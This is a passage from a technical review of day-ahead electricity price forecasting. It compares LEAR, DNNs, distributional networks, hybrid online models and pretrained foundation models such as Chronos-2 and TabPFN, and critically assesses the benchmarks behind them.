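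Earlier distributional networks in energy forecasting used mixtures of normal distributions and more complicated architectures. Marcjasz and co-authors tested their simpler design on German prices against LASSO regressions and DNNs, which they converted to probabilistic forecasts by quantile regression averaging. That method estimates quantiles from point forecasts of the price, so the wind forecast can affect the width of the distribution only through those point forecasts. In the distributional network, every input can affect the width directly, so a still, cold day can have a wider predicted price range than a windy one with the same expected price.

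The distributional network was significantly better than both baselines, but that study covered a single market. In Lipiecki and Weron's later test on data from 2021 to 2025, the network had a lower MAE than LEAR in Germany and Spain but a higher one in Poland.

Other probabilistic models have not clearly replaced the distributional network. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) presents a method that takes 252 inputs and assumes no particular shape for the price distribution. On German data, it produced significantly better forecasts in certain periods but did not beat all the baselines, which included the distributional network. The study also found that neural network models carry complementary information, which is a reason to combine them.

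### Linear models, networks and online learning

The largest claimed improvement over the DNN is recent. In January 2026, El Mahtout and Ziel released a model that adds a linear regression and a small neural network together:

$$\hat{p}_{d,h} = \text{linear part}_{d,h} + \text{NN}_h(x_d)$$

The model combines a linear part with a network that has one hidden layer. The linear part connects the inputs directly to the prices, so the network only has to learn what a regression misses. The model also updates online, adjusting the previous day's weights instead of refitting from scratch.

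For each of seven variants, El Mahtout and Ziel tried 500 combinations of settings and built an ensemble of ten. They began with the combination that did best on the validation data, then repeatedly added whichever one improved the ensemble most. The ensemble's weights change daily and differ by hour, so a model that has recently done badly at 18:00 loses weight for that hour but may keep its weight for 03:00. The researchers used the validation data both to tune the networks and to choose the ensemble members, and they acknowledge that this risks overfitting.

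On German and Spanish prices from January 2023 to January 2025, the best ensembles had MAEs of 11.55 and 10.79. The DNN had MAEs of 13.95 and 12.54, and LEAR had 16.16 and 13.24. LEAR had the lowest RMSE for the first hour of the German day, but other models had lower RMSEs afterwards.

### Whether LEAR and the DNN had the same chances

Both baselines were refitted daily, as were the new models. The baselines lacked the separate solar and wind forecasts but, unlike the new models, used prices from three days earlier and exogenous variables from the previous day and week.

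El Mahtout and Ziel tuned the models less evenly. They selected settings for their own models under daily refitting, as in the real test, but trained each candidate DNN only once. They let the length of the calibration window vary for their own models and fixed it at two years for the baselines. They also gave the DNN 500 trials, a third of the usual number.

The comparison of ten-model ensembles with a single DNN matters most. Averaging four DNNs reduced the error by 5% to 8% in the five markets. The same reduction here would shrink the lead from 17% to roughly 10–13% in Germany and from 14% to 6–9% in Spain, which would still be a larger improvement than NBEATSx achieved.

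Their additional test on the old PJM data uses the same test period as the five-market comparison, so the results can be compared directly. Their ensemble of ten had an MAE of 2.90, which is better than the single DNN they trained themselves (3.08) but worse than the published average of four DNNs (2.86). The interpretable NBEATSx had the same MAE as the ensemble and a lower RMSE. The new models' accuracy gain over the best older networks therefore did not carry over to PJM, although the open dataset lacks the fuel prices and the separate wind and solar forecasts that these models had in Europe.

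The ensemble was still much faster in PJM, completing the two-year test in about nine minutes, while the single DNN took two hours and 22 minutes. Under the rule of Lago and colleagues, a model this fast only has to beat LEAR, and the ensemble's MAE in PJM was lower than the averaged LEAR's 3.01.

The paper's significance tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to. They account for correlation between days, which many studies in the field neglect. But the stated formula sums the 24 hourly forecasts and the 24 prices before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A forecast that is €30 too high at 13:00 and €30 too low at 19:00 would count as perfect if the other hours were right, though a battery owner could lose money by following it. Tests on the sum of absolute errors would fit the reported MAEs better.

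### Where the improvement comes from

El Mahtout and Ziel report enough variants to separate the steps from LEAR to their ensemble. The table follows one of their best designs.

| Model | Germany, MAE | Spain, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 16.16 | 13.24 |
| Small linear model, 15 inputs per hour | 13.86 | 11.97 |
| The same with a hidden layer | 12.39 | 11.69 |
| Weighted average of ten such networks | 11.66 | 10.79 |

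About half of the total reduction in both countries comes from the first step, which involves no nonlinearity. The small linear model is an ordinary regression fitted with neural network software. The number of inputs does not explain its success, because a version with 175 inputs did about equally well. The small model minimises absolute errors, while LEAR minimises squared ones. This should help the small model's MAE, but its RMSE was lower too. The other possible explanations are the separate wind and solar forecasts, the tuned calibration window and the online updates. Online updating is unlikely to be the main one, because it improved the full network's MAE by only 3%. The paper does not test the others separately.

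The hidden layer made a difference of 11% in Germany but only 2% in Spain. Interactions between wind, demand and fuel prices may matter more in Germany, though two markets are too few to tell. Combining a linear part with the network, the most original feature of the architecture, contributed little once there was an ensemble. An ensemble of ten networks without the linear part had the same MAE in Germany (11.66) and a 1% higher MAE in Spain.

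Averaging improved accuracy by 6% in Germany and 8% in Spain, and it also helps linear models. An ensemble of ten small linear models had an MAE of 12.65 in Germany and 11.32 in Spain, about 9% and 10% lower than the DNN's. In Spain, the ensemble was more accurate than any individual neural network in the study.

The new networks' lead also depends on how much the market is changing. In the separate three-year German test, a single new network had an MAE 6% below the DNN's in the months before the price crisis, 17% below during it and 31% below in the following year. Outdated settings cannot fully explain this widening gap, because El Mahtout and Ziel also chose their own models' settings before the crisis. Their models could still adapt through brief daily training on recent prices, while the DNN in that test was retrained from scratch each day on a full year of data, which still included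 crisis prices for much of 2023.

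## Small and noisy datasets: when simple models win

Forecasters of day-ahead prices cannot collect more data at will, because each day adds only one auction. The oldest auctions may reflect market conditions that no longer hold, and part of every price is unpredictable. Under these conditions, a simple model can forecast better than a flexible one, even when the flexible model more closely represents how the market works.

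### Noise, bias and estimation error

Let $f(x)$ be the average price to expect given the inputs $x$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of actual prices around that average. The expected squared error of a forecast $\hat{p}(x)$ then has three parts:

$$E\left[(p-\hat{p}(x))^2\right] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\left(f(x)-E[\hat{p}(x)]\right)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}(x))}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

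Noise comes from things that the inputs do not reveal, such as a change in one large generator's bids, and no model can remove it. The other two parts, bias and estimation error, describe what would happen if we fitted the same model to many alternative histories of the market, each with its own random events. The bias is the gap between the average forecast across these histories and $f(x)$. A linear model is biased on evenings when wind matters more than usual, because its coefficient for wind is fixed. The estimation error is the variance of the forecasts across histories.

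In an invented example, the expected price on a windless evening is €150, and actual prices vary around it with a standard deviation of €20. A linear model fitted on one year of data forecasts €140 on average, with a standard deviation of €5 across different one-year training datasets. A network fitted on the same amount of data forecasts €148 on average, with a standard deviation of €15. The variance of each model's forecasts is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of training data, so four years of data would cut it to about a quarter.

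| | Noise | Squared bias | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one year | 400 | 100 | 25 | 525 |
| Network, one year | 400 | 4 | 225 | 629 |
| Linear model, four years | 400 | 100 | 6 | 506 |
| Network, four years | 400 | 4 | 56 | 460 |

The network has almost no bias, but with one year of data its estimation error outweighs that advantage. It needs more data, such as four years, to forecast more accurately than the simpler model.

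### What an extra input costs

For ordinary least squares, statisticians can calculate the estimation error exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that the linear model is correct, its p inputs follow a joint normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the n days are independent. The estimated coefficients then scatter around the true ones with covariance $\sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1}$, where X is the table of inputs. The average of $(X'X)^{-1}$ over many samples is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. For a new day drawn from the same distribution, the expected estimation error is therefore

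$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma^{-1})}{n-p-1} = \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

The table applies this to a small regression and to LEAR's full list of inputs, with calibration windows of 8 weeks and 4 years. (It treats every day in the window as usable, although LEAR loses the first week.)

| Inputs | Days | Added squared error, as a share of the noise variance | Resulting increase in RMSE |
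|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56 | 28% | 13% |
| 12 | 1,456 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 247 | 1,456 | 20% | 10% |
| 247 | 56 | No unique solution | – |

LEAR can still use an 8-week training window because its LASSO penalty adds some bias but greatly reduces estimation error. In Nord Pool, the 8-week version was slightly more accurate than the 4-year one.

Neural networks face the same trade-off, but no comparable formula gives their estimation error from the size of the network. The DNN can have more weights than training prices and still beat LEAR. Early stopping and the hidden layers shared by all 24 hours constrain it much more than the number of weights suggests.

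### When the extra structure is worth estimating

A small model that leaves out something relevant has a bias, which acts as additional noise when the model is fitted. If the omitted part has variance b and is unrelated to the included inputs, the expected squared error of the small model is

$$(\sigma^2 + b)\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

The large model avoids b but pays for its extra coefficients. Suppose that a regression with 247 inputs captures everything predictable and that one with 12 inputs misses part of it. How much data the large model needs before it wins depends on how big the missed part is compared with the noise:

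| Missed structure, as a share of the noise variance | Days of data at which the large model draws level |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1,030 (2.8 years) |
| 10% | 2,600 (7 years) |
| 5% | 4,950 (almost 14 years) |

The amount of data a large model needs depends on noise as much as on structure. If the structure a simple model misses accounts for 10% of its error variance, doubling the noise variance cuts that share to about 5%, and the large model needs nearly twice as much data to outperform it. An interaction between wind generation and gas prices may therefore be worth estimating in one market but not in a noisier one, even if it exists in both.

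Uniejewski's regressions on Spanish and German prices give a rough check on this arithmetic. With two years of data, the formula implies that 229 inputs add about 46% to the noise variance in Spain, while 17 inputs add 2%. If the extra inputs had been useless, the large regression's RMSE would have been about 19% higher than the small one's. It was only 5% higher, so the extra inputs did contain useful information, but not enough to offset the noise they added. In Germany they contained enough, and the large regression's RMSE was 6% lower. Prices are neither normally distributed nor independent from day to day, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

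### Short monthly series

The best-known evidence that simple models win on small datasets comes from the M competitions, a series of open forecasting contests. The third, M3, had 3,003 series from business, economics and demography. In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) took 1,045 of the monthly M3 series and held back the last 18 months of each. They fitted eight statistical and ten machine learning methods to the earlier months, one series at a time. Each series had at most 126 months for fitting.

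The table shows some of the results for forecasts one month ahead. The fit error is a scaled squared error on the months used for fitting.

| Method | Fit error | sMAPE of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, automatically selected | 2.30 | 7.12% |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19% |
| Bayesian network, the best machine learning method | 2.11 | 8.17% |
| Naive forecast adjusted for the season | 3.66 | 8.58% |
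| Radial basis network | 1.66 | 9.57% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 1.84 | 11.67% |

All three networks in the table fit the past data better than exponential smoothing but forecast less accurately, a sign of overfitting. Eight of the ten machine learning methods had a higher sMAPE than even the naive forecast. The plain feedforward network used up to five past months as inputs and had twice as many hidden units as inputs, plus one, so it had up to 78 weights for about a hundred observations.

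Removing the seasonal pattern beforehand and adding it back afterwards left the same network less to learn and lowered its error from 9.15% to 8.16%. Makridakis and colleagues chose the preprocessing by its results on the 18 test months, a mistake that normally makes a new method look better than it is. Although this helped the networks, they were still less accurate than the simpler models.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

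The next competition seemed to confirm the result. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), none of the six pure machine learning entries beat the benchmark, a simple combination of statistical methods, and only one beat the naive forecast. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical approaches.

But the winner was partly a neural network, and its error was close to 10% below the benchmark's. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2019) describes how the winning method fits exponential smoothing and an LSTM within one framework. Exponential smoothing supplies structure that a network would otherwise have to estimate from a short series. The runner-up combined seven statistical methods with one machine learning method and used a machine learning algorithm to calculate the weights for averaging them.

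*Forecasting with sktime* (2020) later found that simple off-the-shelf methods using only machine learning beat the statistical ones on the hourly M4 series and came close to the winner. Those series have hundreds of observations each.

The M5 competition of 2020 reversed the earlier ranking. Teams had to forecast 42,840 series of daily Walmart sales 28 days ahead (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M5 Accuracy competition*, 2020). They had more than five years of history, along with data on prices, promotions and special events. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, and neural networks were clearly better than the statistical methods, according to *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023).

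The models' success depended on who built them, and only 7.5% of the teams in M5 beat the best benchmark, an automatically selected exponential smoothing model. The final ranking also used a single four-week test period, so the order of the leading teams means little. The broader reversal is more credible, but M5 differed from M4 in having longer histories, closely related series and exogenous variables, any of which could have helped the more flexible methods.

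Januschowski, Callot and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods* that the distinction between machine learning and statistical methods reflects no fundamental difference and is "probably of a tribal nature". The winner of the M4 forecasting competition fits neither category. Electricity researchers call LEAR, a penalised linear regression, statistical, while one of the main studies of sample size counts a close relative of it as machine learning.

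### Adding one observation at a time

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares suspected that the 2018 result depended on the short series. For *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), they collected 90 series from many fields, cut each to 1,000 observations, and compared five statistical methods with five machine learning methods. Each method first learned from 18 observations and forecast the 19th, then learned from 19 and forecast the 20th, and so on to the end of the series.

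The statistical methods were more accurate on average with up to 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the 2018 study, but machine learning overtook them with more data. Over the whole range of sample sizes, a model that combines rules with small regressions had the best average rank out of ten, at 5.11. ARIMA came second with 5.26, so the typical difference was small.

The result changed when each method had to forecast 18 steps ahead. Machine learning still improved with more data, but it only matched the statistical methods, and ARIMA had the best average rank. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that longer forecasts may need more data, and that errors may have accumulated because their procedure used each machine learning forecast as an input for the next. A day-ahead price model avoids this accumulation by forecasting all 24 hours directly.

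Their crossover point is also a poor guide to electricity prices because the machine learning methods had only 10 past values as inputs, against about 240 for the DNN, and none was a neural network. Still, the experiment shows that the ranking of two methods can depend on where the researcher cuts off the data.

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained models with decision tree methods on 54 energy datasets. Forecast errors correlated strongly with spectral entropy, which is low when a few regular cycles explain most of a series and high when the variation is spread over all frequencies, as in pure noise. A longer stretch of recent history improved forecasts only up to a point. However, the datasets differ in much besides noise. A controlled experiment would isolate its effect by adding noise to the same series in steps.

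In their review of earlier work, Obermeier and colleagues note that the short histories typical of energy forecasting often favour small models with hand-made inputs. Their main exception is the Belgian day-ahead market, where, on six years of prices, a deep feedforward network had an sMAPE of 12.3%, compared with 13.7% to 13.9% for gradient-boosted trees and 14.7% to 15.3% for random forests.

### One network for many series

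Each network in the 2018 study learned from a single series of about a hundred values. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy called cross-learning, training each network on all 1,045 series from that study together. They tuned four architectures, trained 50 networks of each, and took the median of the forecasts.

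| Method | Learns from | sMAPE, average of 18 months | One month ahead | 18 months ahead | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network of 2018 | Each series alone | 12.29% | 7.98% | 17.20% | 83 minutes |
| ARIMA and exponential smoothing, combined | Each series alone | 10.97% | 7.91% | 15.07% | 78 minutes |
| 50 feedforward networks | All series | 11.51% | 10.35% | 14.08% | 23 hours |
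| 50 DeepAR networks (recurrent) | All series | 11.25% | 8.05% | 15.16% | 6 days |
| 200 networks of four architectures | All series | 10.41% | 8.55% | 13.81% | 14 days |

The combination of 200 networks had a 5% lower error than the two statistical models. None of the four architectures achieved this alone, even with 50 networks each. Averaging reduces the estimation error from random starting weights, and diverse architectures reduce it further. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200.

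The feedforward networks improved by 6% on their 2018 counterpart. Cross-learning is one possible reason, but the newer networks also had better tuning and averaging. The tuning alone took about 7,300 hours of computing, which the table does not include.

Pooling data across series does not help a model that is too inflexible to use it. Makridakis and colleagues also fitted one linear regression to all the M3 series of each frequency. Its sMAPE over all 3,003 series was 16.99%, worse than the naive forecast's 15.46%. It had plenty of data, but one set of coefficients could not describe thousands of different seasonal patterns, so the bias was large. On yearly series, which have no seasons, it slightly outperformed ARIMA.

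In M5, all 50 of the best methods used some form of cross-learning. The DNN does something similar on a small scale by learning all 24 hourly prices through shared hidden layers.

### Six days of prices or three hundred

*Size Matters* (Fezzi and Mosetti, 2020) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on sample size in electricity price forecasting. Fezzi and Mosetti forecast each hour separately in Nord Pool and Italy, using models with up to 64 coefficients. For every model and hour, they used 2015 data to choose the best calibration window, from a few days to all the available data, and tested that choice on 2016 data.

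The simplest regression predicts the logarithm of the price from the logarithm of forecast demand alone, so it has only two coefficients. It performed best when fitted to about six days of data.

| Model | Coefficients | Windows chosen in Nord Pool | MAE, Nord Pool | MAE, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | – | – | 2.53 | 4.75 |
| Regression on demand only | 2 | 5 to 11 days | 1.97 | 4.23 |
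| Regression on demand, past prices and weekdays | 14 | 56 days to all data | 2.09 | 4.06 |
| Smaller network | 25 | 75 days to all data | 2.47 | 5.47 |
| Larger network | 64 | 300 days to all data | 2.33 | 4.79 |

(The naive figures are averages of the published hourly errors.)

In Nord Pool, the two-coefficient regression had the lowest error of all the models in 13 of the 24 hours. In Italy, it was best in only two hours, the 14-coefficient regression was best overall, and both networks did worse than the naive forecast.

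By the formula above, fitting two coefficients on six days adds more than half of the noise variance. The regression still won because a longer window was worse. During the morning peak, around 10:00, prices moved with conditions that demand does not capture, such as the amount of water in Nordic reservoirs. A fit on the last six days reflects the current price level, while a fit on 300 days averages over many levels. For the tenth hour of the day, the longer window raised the MAE from 3.19 to 7.62.

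A researcher who gave every model the same 300-day window to be fair would have concluded that the two-coefficient regression was useless. Using a separate window for each model lowered the error of the best available model in 39 of the 48 combinations of hour and market. The improvement was significant at the 10% level in 21 of them.

The simplest regression performed best during the volatile daytime hours, while larger models with longer windows performed best at night. Noise alone cannot explain this, because noisier prices call for fewer coefficients but a longer window, and shorter windows worked better during the day. Fezzi and Mosetti give a more likely reason, which is that the way prices form is less stable at peak times.

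The study is better evidence about window length than about neural networks in general. We can infer little about the DNN from its networks, because each one forecast a single hour from seven inputs or fewer and had at most three years of history. The comparison also left out LEAR, which can use a long list of inputs even on a short window.

### Borrowing data from other markets

Training on many series worked well in the M5 competition, so a forecaster with little historical data might train a network on several power markets and apply it to one. Sgarlato reviews the evidence for this kind of transfer and finds that it has worked only in a very simplified setting, where the inputs were past temperatures, past prices and the day of the week. It is an open question whether transfer still helps a model that already has forecasts of demand, wind and solar output.

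Similar markets have similar weather and trade electricity, so their data largely overlap. Different markets add new information, but the model then needs inputs that explain how they differ. For example, low wind raises prices far more in a system that relies on wind farms than in one that relies on hydropower reservoirs. Each such input adds coefficients to estimate, which offsets some of the benefit of the extra data.

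A simple calculation shows how quickly repetition reduces the benefit. Suppose that ten markets share the same average effect, and that the random errors in any two of them have a correlation of 0.7. For estimating that effect, the ten together are worth only

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.7} \approx 1.4$$

independent markets. The correlation is an assumption, but European markets do share gas prices, weather systems and an auction algorithm. Walmart's thousands of products are probably a poor guide to what a few dozen bidding zones can offer.

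### When old data mislead

More history normally reduces estimation error, but it also adds bias when the market has changed. Gandhi and Burger estimate, for example, that the effect of a gigawatt of wind on German prices doubled from €2.50 to €5 between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. A linear model that learns equally from both autumns will estimate the effect at about €3.75. On a day in late 2026 with 10 gigawatts less wind than usual, its forecast will then be €12.50 too low. Ten times as many days from the same two autumns would make the €3.75 estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

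A flexible model could in principle learn that the effect of wind depends on the price of gas, and so use both autumns correctly, but only if the change works through an input that varied in the training data. Sgarlato describes a forecasting study that had seven years of data and still had to drop available generating capacity as an input. Its relationship with prices had changed, so what the model had learned no longer held outside the training data.

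European forecasters who rely on public data are also limited by the grid operators' shared platform, which starts in 2015. The ten years or so since then include a pandemic, a gas crisis and a large expansion of solar power, so far fewer auctions resemble tomorrow's than the platform has on record.

One response is to average over calibration windows, as LEAR does. Another is to search the data for break points, dates at which the relationships changed, and fit the model only to later data. Zaborowski and Weron compare these two approaches in four European markets in *Forecasting electricity prices in the day-ahead market* (2025), with 2023 to 2025 as the test period.

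Forecasters can also make up for missing data with knowledge of how the market works. Sgarlato points out that a model that calculates prices from supply and demand curves needs, strictly speaking, no training data at all. Adding some of this structure to a statistical model lowered its normalised RMSE by about 0.1 during daytime hours. However, the model can then no longer discover relationships its designer did not expect.

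Simpler models do not always win when the market changes. LEAR overtook the DNN in Germany after the price crisis, but El Mahtout and Ziel's networks, which are updated daily, beat both. How a model discounts old data may matter as much as its flexibility.

### Which conditions favour which model

The switch to 15-minute prices has made data scarce again. With the roughly 430 days available by early December 2026, least squares with 12 inputs would add 3% to the noise variance, and with 247 inputs it would add 136%. At quarter-hourly resolution, the full LEAR model would have 967 inputs, more than twice the number of days. Nobody has yet run a long test on these prices, so the advice for them below is an inference.

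| Situation | What tends to win | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One series with up to about 144 values and no other inputs | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA and similar methods | Measured on 1,045 monthly series, and again on 90 longer ones cut short |
| One series with several hundred values, forecast one step ahead | Flexible methods, by a small margin | Measured on 90 series, without neural networks |
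| Many related series | One flexible model trained on all of them, preferably an average of many networks or trees | Measured on business and retail data, inferred for power markets |
| Volatile hours in which price levels shift quickly | A regression with very few coefficients and a window of about a week | Measured in Nord Pool in 2016, much weaker in Italy, not tested against LEAR |
| About four years of hourly prices with demand and wind forecasts | Averaged DNNs, by 2% to 8% in MAE over averaged LEAR models | Measured in five markets, with data up to 2018 |
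| A recent change of regime | Models that adapt quickly, whether linear or neural | Measured in Germany for some networks, otherwise inferred |
| About a year of quarter-hourly prices | A small or heavily penalised regression | Inferred from the arithmetic of estimation error |
| A short history in one market and long ones in others | Unclear | Transfer measured only with very few inputs |

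## Pretrained foundation models against market-specific baselines

A network trained on one market has to learn its weights from a few thousand auctions at most. Developers train a foundation model once on a large collection of other data, and a forecaster then applies it to a new market without changing the weights. This zero-shot use avoids the tuning and daily refitting that the DNN needs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether the forecasts are as good.

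### How a model forecasts without fitting

LEAR condenses a market's recent history into coefficients, which forecasters have to re-estimate as new prices arrive. A foundation model keeps its weights fixed and takes the recent history as part of its input, called the context, along with whatever the forecaster knows about the day ahead. Adding yesterday's prices to the context changes the next forecast without retraining.

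The models below are all transformers, which relate the parts of their input to one another through a mechanism named attention. A much simplified version forecasts the price as a weighted average of past prices:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_i w_i\, p_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ measures how similar past day i is to the day ahead. Suppose the context contains three days with evening prices of €90, €120 and €300, and the day ahead is cold and windless, like the third. With similarities of 0, 1 and 3, the weights are 4%, 11% and 84%, and the forecast is about €271. Pretraining determines how the model calculates similarity. Real models combine many such steps with other calculations, so their forecasts are not limited to averages of past prices.

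### Time series models and tabular models

Developers typically train time series foundation models by cutting series from many fields, such as retail, transport and energy, into short segments and having the network predict segments hidden from it. Some also add artificial series to the training data.

Tabular models learn from tables instead. For electricity prices, each past day is a row, with columns for inputs such as the wind forecast and a final column for the price in one particular hour. The last row is the day ahead, and the model predicts its missing price.

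TabPFN, a tabular model from the company Prior Labs, has learned only from synthetic tables. Its developers defined a large family of random data-generating processes, drew processes from it, and produced a table from each. They then trained the network to predict hidden values from the visible rows. If D stands for the visible rows, x for the inputs of a hidden case and y for its true value, training minimises the average over all these tables of

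$$-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$$

where $q_\theta$ is the probability density that a network with weights θ assigns to the true value. The best forecast any network could give under this rule is

$$q(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi$$

This formula averages the forecasts of all the processes φ in the family, weighting each process by its probability given the visible rows. Suppose only two processes were possible. In one, wind has a fixed effect on the price, which gives a forecast of €110. In the other, the effect grows with the price of gas, which gives €150. If the past days make the second process nine times as probable as the first, the average forecast is €146. With fewer days, the evidence would be weaker and the forecast distribution would spread over both possibilities. TabPFN approximates this kind of average in a single pass, without listing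 or fitting any processes.

Lipiecki and Weron tested the following models, among others:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Pretraining data | Use of exogenous variables | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 million | Real and synthetic series | As parallel series | 21 quantiles |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | 200 million | Real and synthetic series | Through a separate linear regression | 9 quantiles |
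| Moirai-2 | Salesforce | 11 million | Real and synthetic series | None | 9 quantiles, extended by repeated forecasting |
| TabPFN-3 | Prior Labs | 58 million | Synthetic tables | As columns | Full distribution |
| Mitra | Amazon | 72 million | Synthetic tables | As columns | Mean only |

TabPFN-TS is a variant that first turns a time series into a table by generating suitable columns.

### Seventeen pretrained models on past prices alone

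In *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Hornek and colleagues tested 17 versions of six pretrained time series models, most of them released in 2024. The test covered five countries in 2024, and the models' only input was past prices.

The strongest baseline was MSTL, which splits a series into a trend and its daily and weekly patterns. Hornek and colleagues also included an elastic net, a penalised linear regression related to LEAR, but it used one week of prices as inputs, had no demand or wind forecasts, and was trained on 12 weeks of data. They tested neither LEAR itself nor the DNN.

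Hornek and colleagues conclude in their abstract that no pretrained model significantly outperformed MSTL, but their detailed results contain one exception, the small version of Chronos-Bolt in France. This is weak evidence against that conclusion, because comparing 17 model versions with MSTL in five countries requires 85 tests, and at the 10% level a single significant result could easily occur by chance.

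In the study, several versions of Chronos-Bolt significantly outperformed the elastic net in France and Austria. Obermeier and colleagues' harsher description of the study, as showing that machine learning models trained for the task consistently beat every pretrained one, is therefore wrong.

The older Chronos-T5 models did much worse. In Germany, none of them significantly beat a forecast that copies the previous day's prices. Chronos-Bolt, released eight months after Chronos-T5, was significantly better, so results for one generation of these models are a poor guide to the next. Larger models were not always more accurate either, since the TimesFM version with 500 million weights did worse than the one with 200 million.

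One disadvantage for the pretrained models was that each received only one week of prices, while MSTL could estimate the weekly pattern from 12 weeks. Hornek and colleagues acknowledge that other input lengths and exogenous variables might change the results.

### An old competition and a new dataset

Pan and Ezzat tested four pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TabPFN-TS and TOTO (from the software company Datadog), both with and without exogenous variables. Each model received 2,048 hours of context, or about 12 weeks.

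Pan and Ezzat's first dataset comes from the price track of the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014. They scored their own models under the competition's rules and merged them with the original entries into a ranking of 33. The ratings measure improvement over the organisers' simple benchmark. The 2014 winner still came first, with 71.7%. The best pretrained model, TOTO without exogenous variables, came eighth with 63.5%, behind five of the original teams and two networks that Pan and Ezzat trained from scratch, TiDE (second) and TSMixer (fifth).

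This ranking deserves little weight because it rests on 288 hourly prices, from the competition's 12 scored tasks, each covering one day. The difference between second and eighth place could easily be chance.

The second dataset is more informative because its test period covers all of 2025. The exogenous variables include demand, solar output and fuel prices. In the table, "spike hours" are those with the lowest 5% and highest 5% of prices.

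| Model | MAE, all hours | MAE, other hours | MAE, spike hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | 3.92 | 3.56 | 7.22 |
| Chronos-2 with exogenous variables | 4.11 | 3.71 | 7.69 |
| CING-LEAR | 4.20 | 3.82 | 7.62 |
| TabPFN-TS with exogenous variables | 4.52 | 4.07 | 8.58 |
| Auto-ARIMA with exogenous variables | 4.64 | 4.18 | 8.78 |
| Chronos-2, prices only | 4.70 | 4.17 | 9.50 |
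| DNN | 4.94 | 4.47 | 9.22 |
| TimesFM-2.5, prices only | 4.97 | 4.33 | 10.71 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with exogenous variables | 4.98 | 4.51 | 9.23 |
| LEAR | 5.02 | 4.44 | 10.26 |
| TiDE, the best general-purpose network | 5.68 | 5.36 | 8.91 |

Chronos-2's error is 18% lower than plain LEAR's, but only 2% lower than that of CING-LEAR, the LEAR variant with a group penalty. Pan and Ezzat report no significance test for the 2% difference. The study's conclusion therefore depends heavily on CING-LEAR, a linear model that few other researchers have used.

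Auto-ARIMA did surprisingly well for an automatic, general-purpose method. It beat the DNN, plain LEAR, all six general-purpose networks and every pretrained model that had only past prices. But its probability forecasts were poor at the 5% quantile, where its average pinball loss was 26.1, compared with 0.58 for Chronos-2. A loss that large would result if the forecast quantile were typically about 520 below the actual price, which would make it useless for judging the risk of low prices.

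### Averaging a pretrained model with a LEAR variant

The best forecast in the study is a plain average of the Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR forecasts. Its MAE is 4.5% lower than Chronos-2's and 6.7% lower than CING-LEAR's, and it is more accurate than both models in spike hours and in other hours. Pan and Ezzat infer that the two models capture complementary information.

That seems likely, since one model learned from thousands of unrelated series and the other from this market alone. But they averaged the two models that had performed best on the test data, and a forecaster at the start of 2025 would not have known which two to pick. The study also lacks an obvious control, an average of several CING-LEAR models. Averaging over calibration windows improves plain LEAR, so this might achieve much of the same gain without any pretrained model.

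Other researchers use pretrained models as part of a larger system. Lipiecki and Weron review one such method, FutureBoosting, in which a pretrained model forecasts explanatory variables that are not yet available and a regression uses those forecasts to predict the price. The combination was more accurate than either part alone.

### Five years in three markets

Lipiecki and Weron's five-year test in Germany, Poland and Spain is the most demanding so far. Its two baselines, an averaged LEAR and the distributional network, were built for electricity prices.

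The models received unusually similar inputs. TabPFN-2 and TabPFN-3 were given the same 1,449 past days as the network, with the same prices, demand forecasts, renewable forecasts, fuel prices and carbon prices. These inputs form a table with 245 columns. The time series models received the same kinds of data as continuous series, except for Moirai-2, which received only 364 days of prices.

The table shows the CRPS (lower is better).

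| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 9.64 | 8.35 |
| TabPFN-2 | 9.55 | 9.90 | 8.29 |
| Distributional network | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2, synthetic data only | 11.53 | 10.62 | 9.66 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Mitra | 12.08 | 11.33 | 9.66 |
| LEAR | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
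| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

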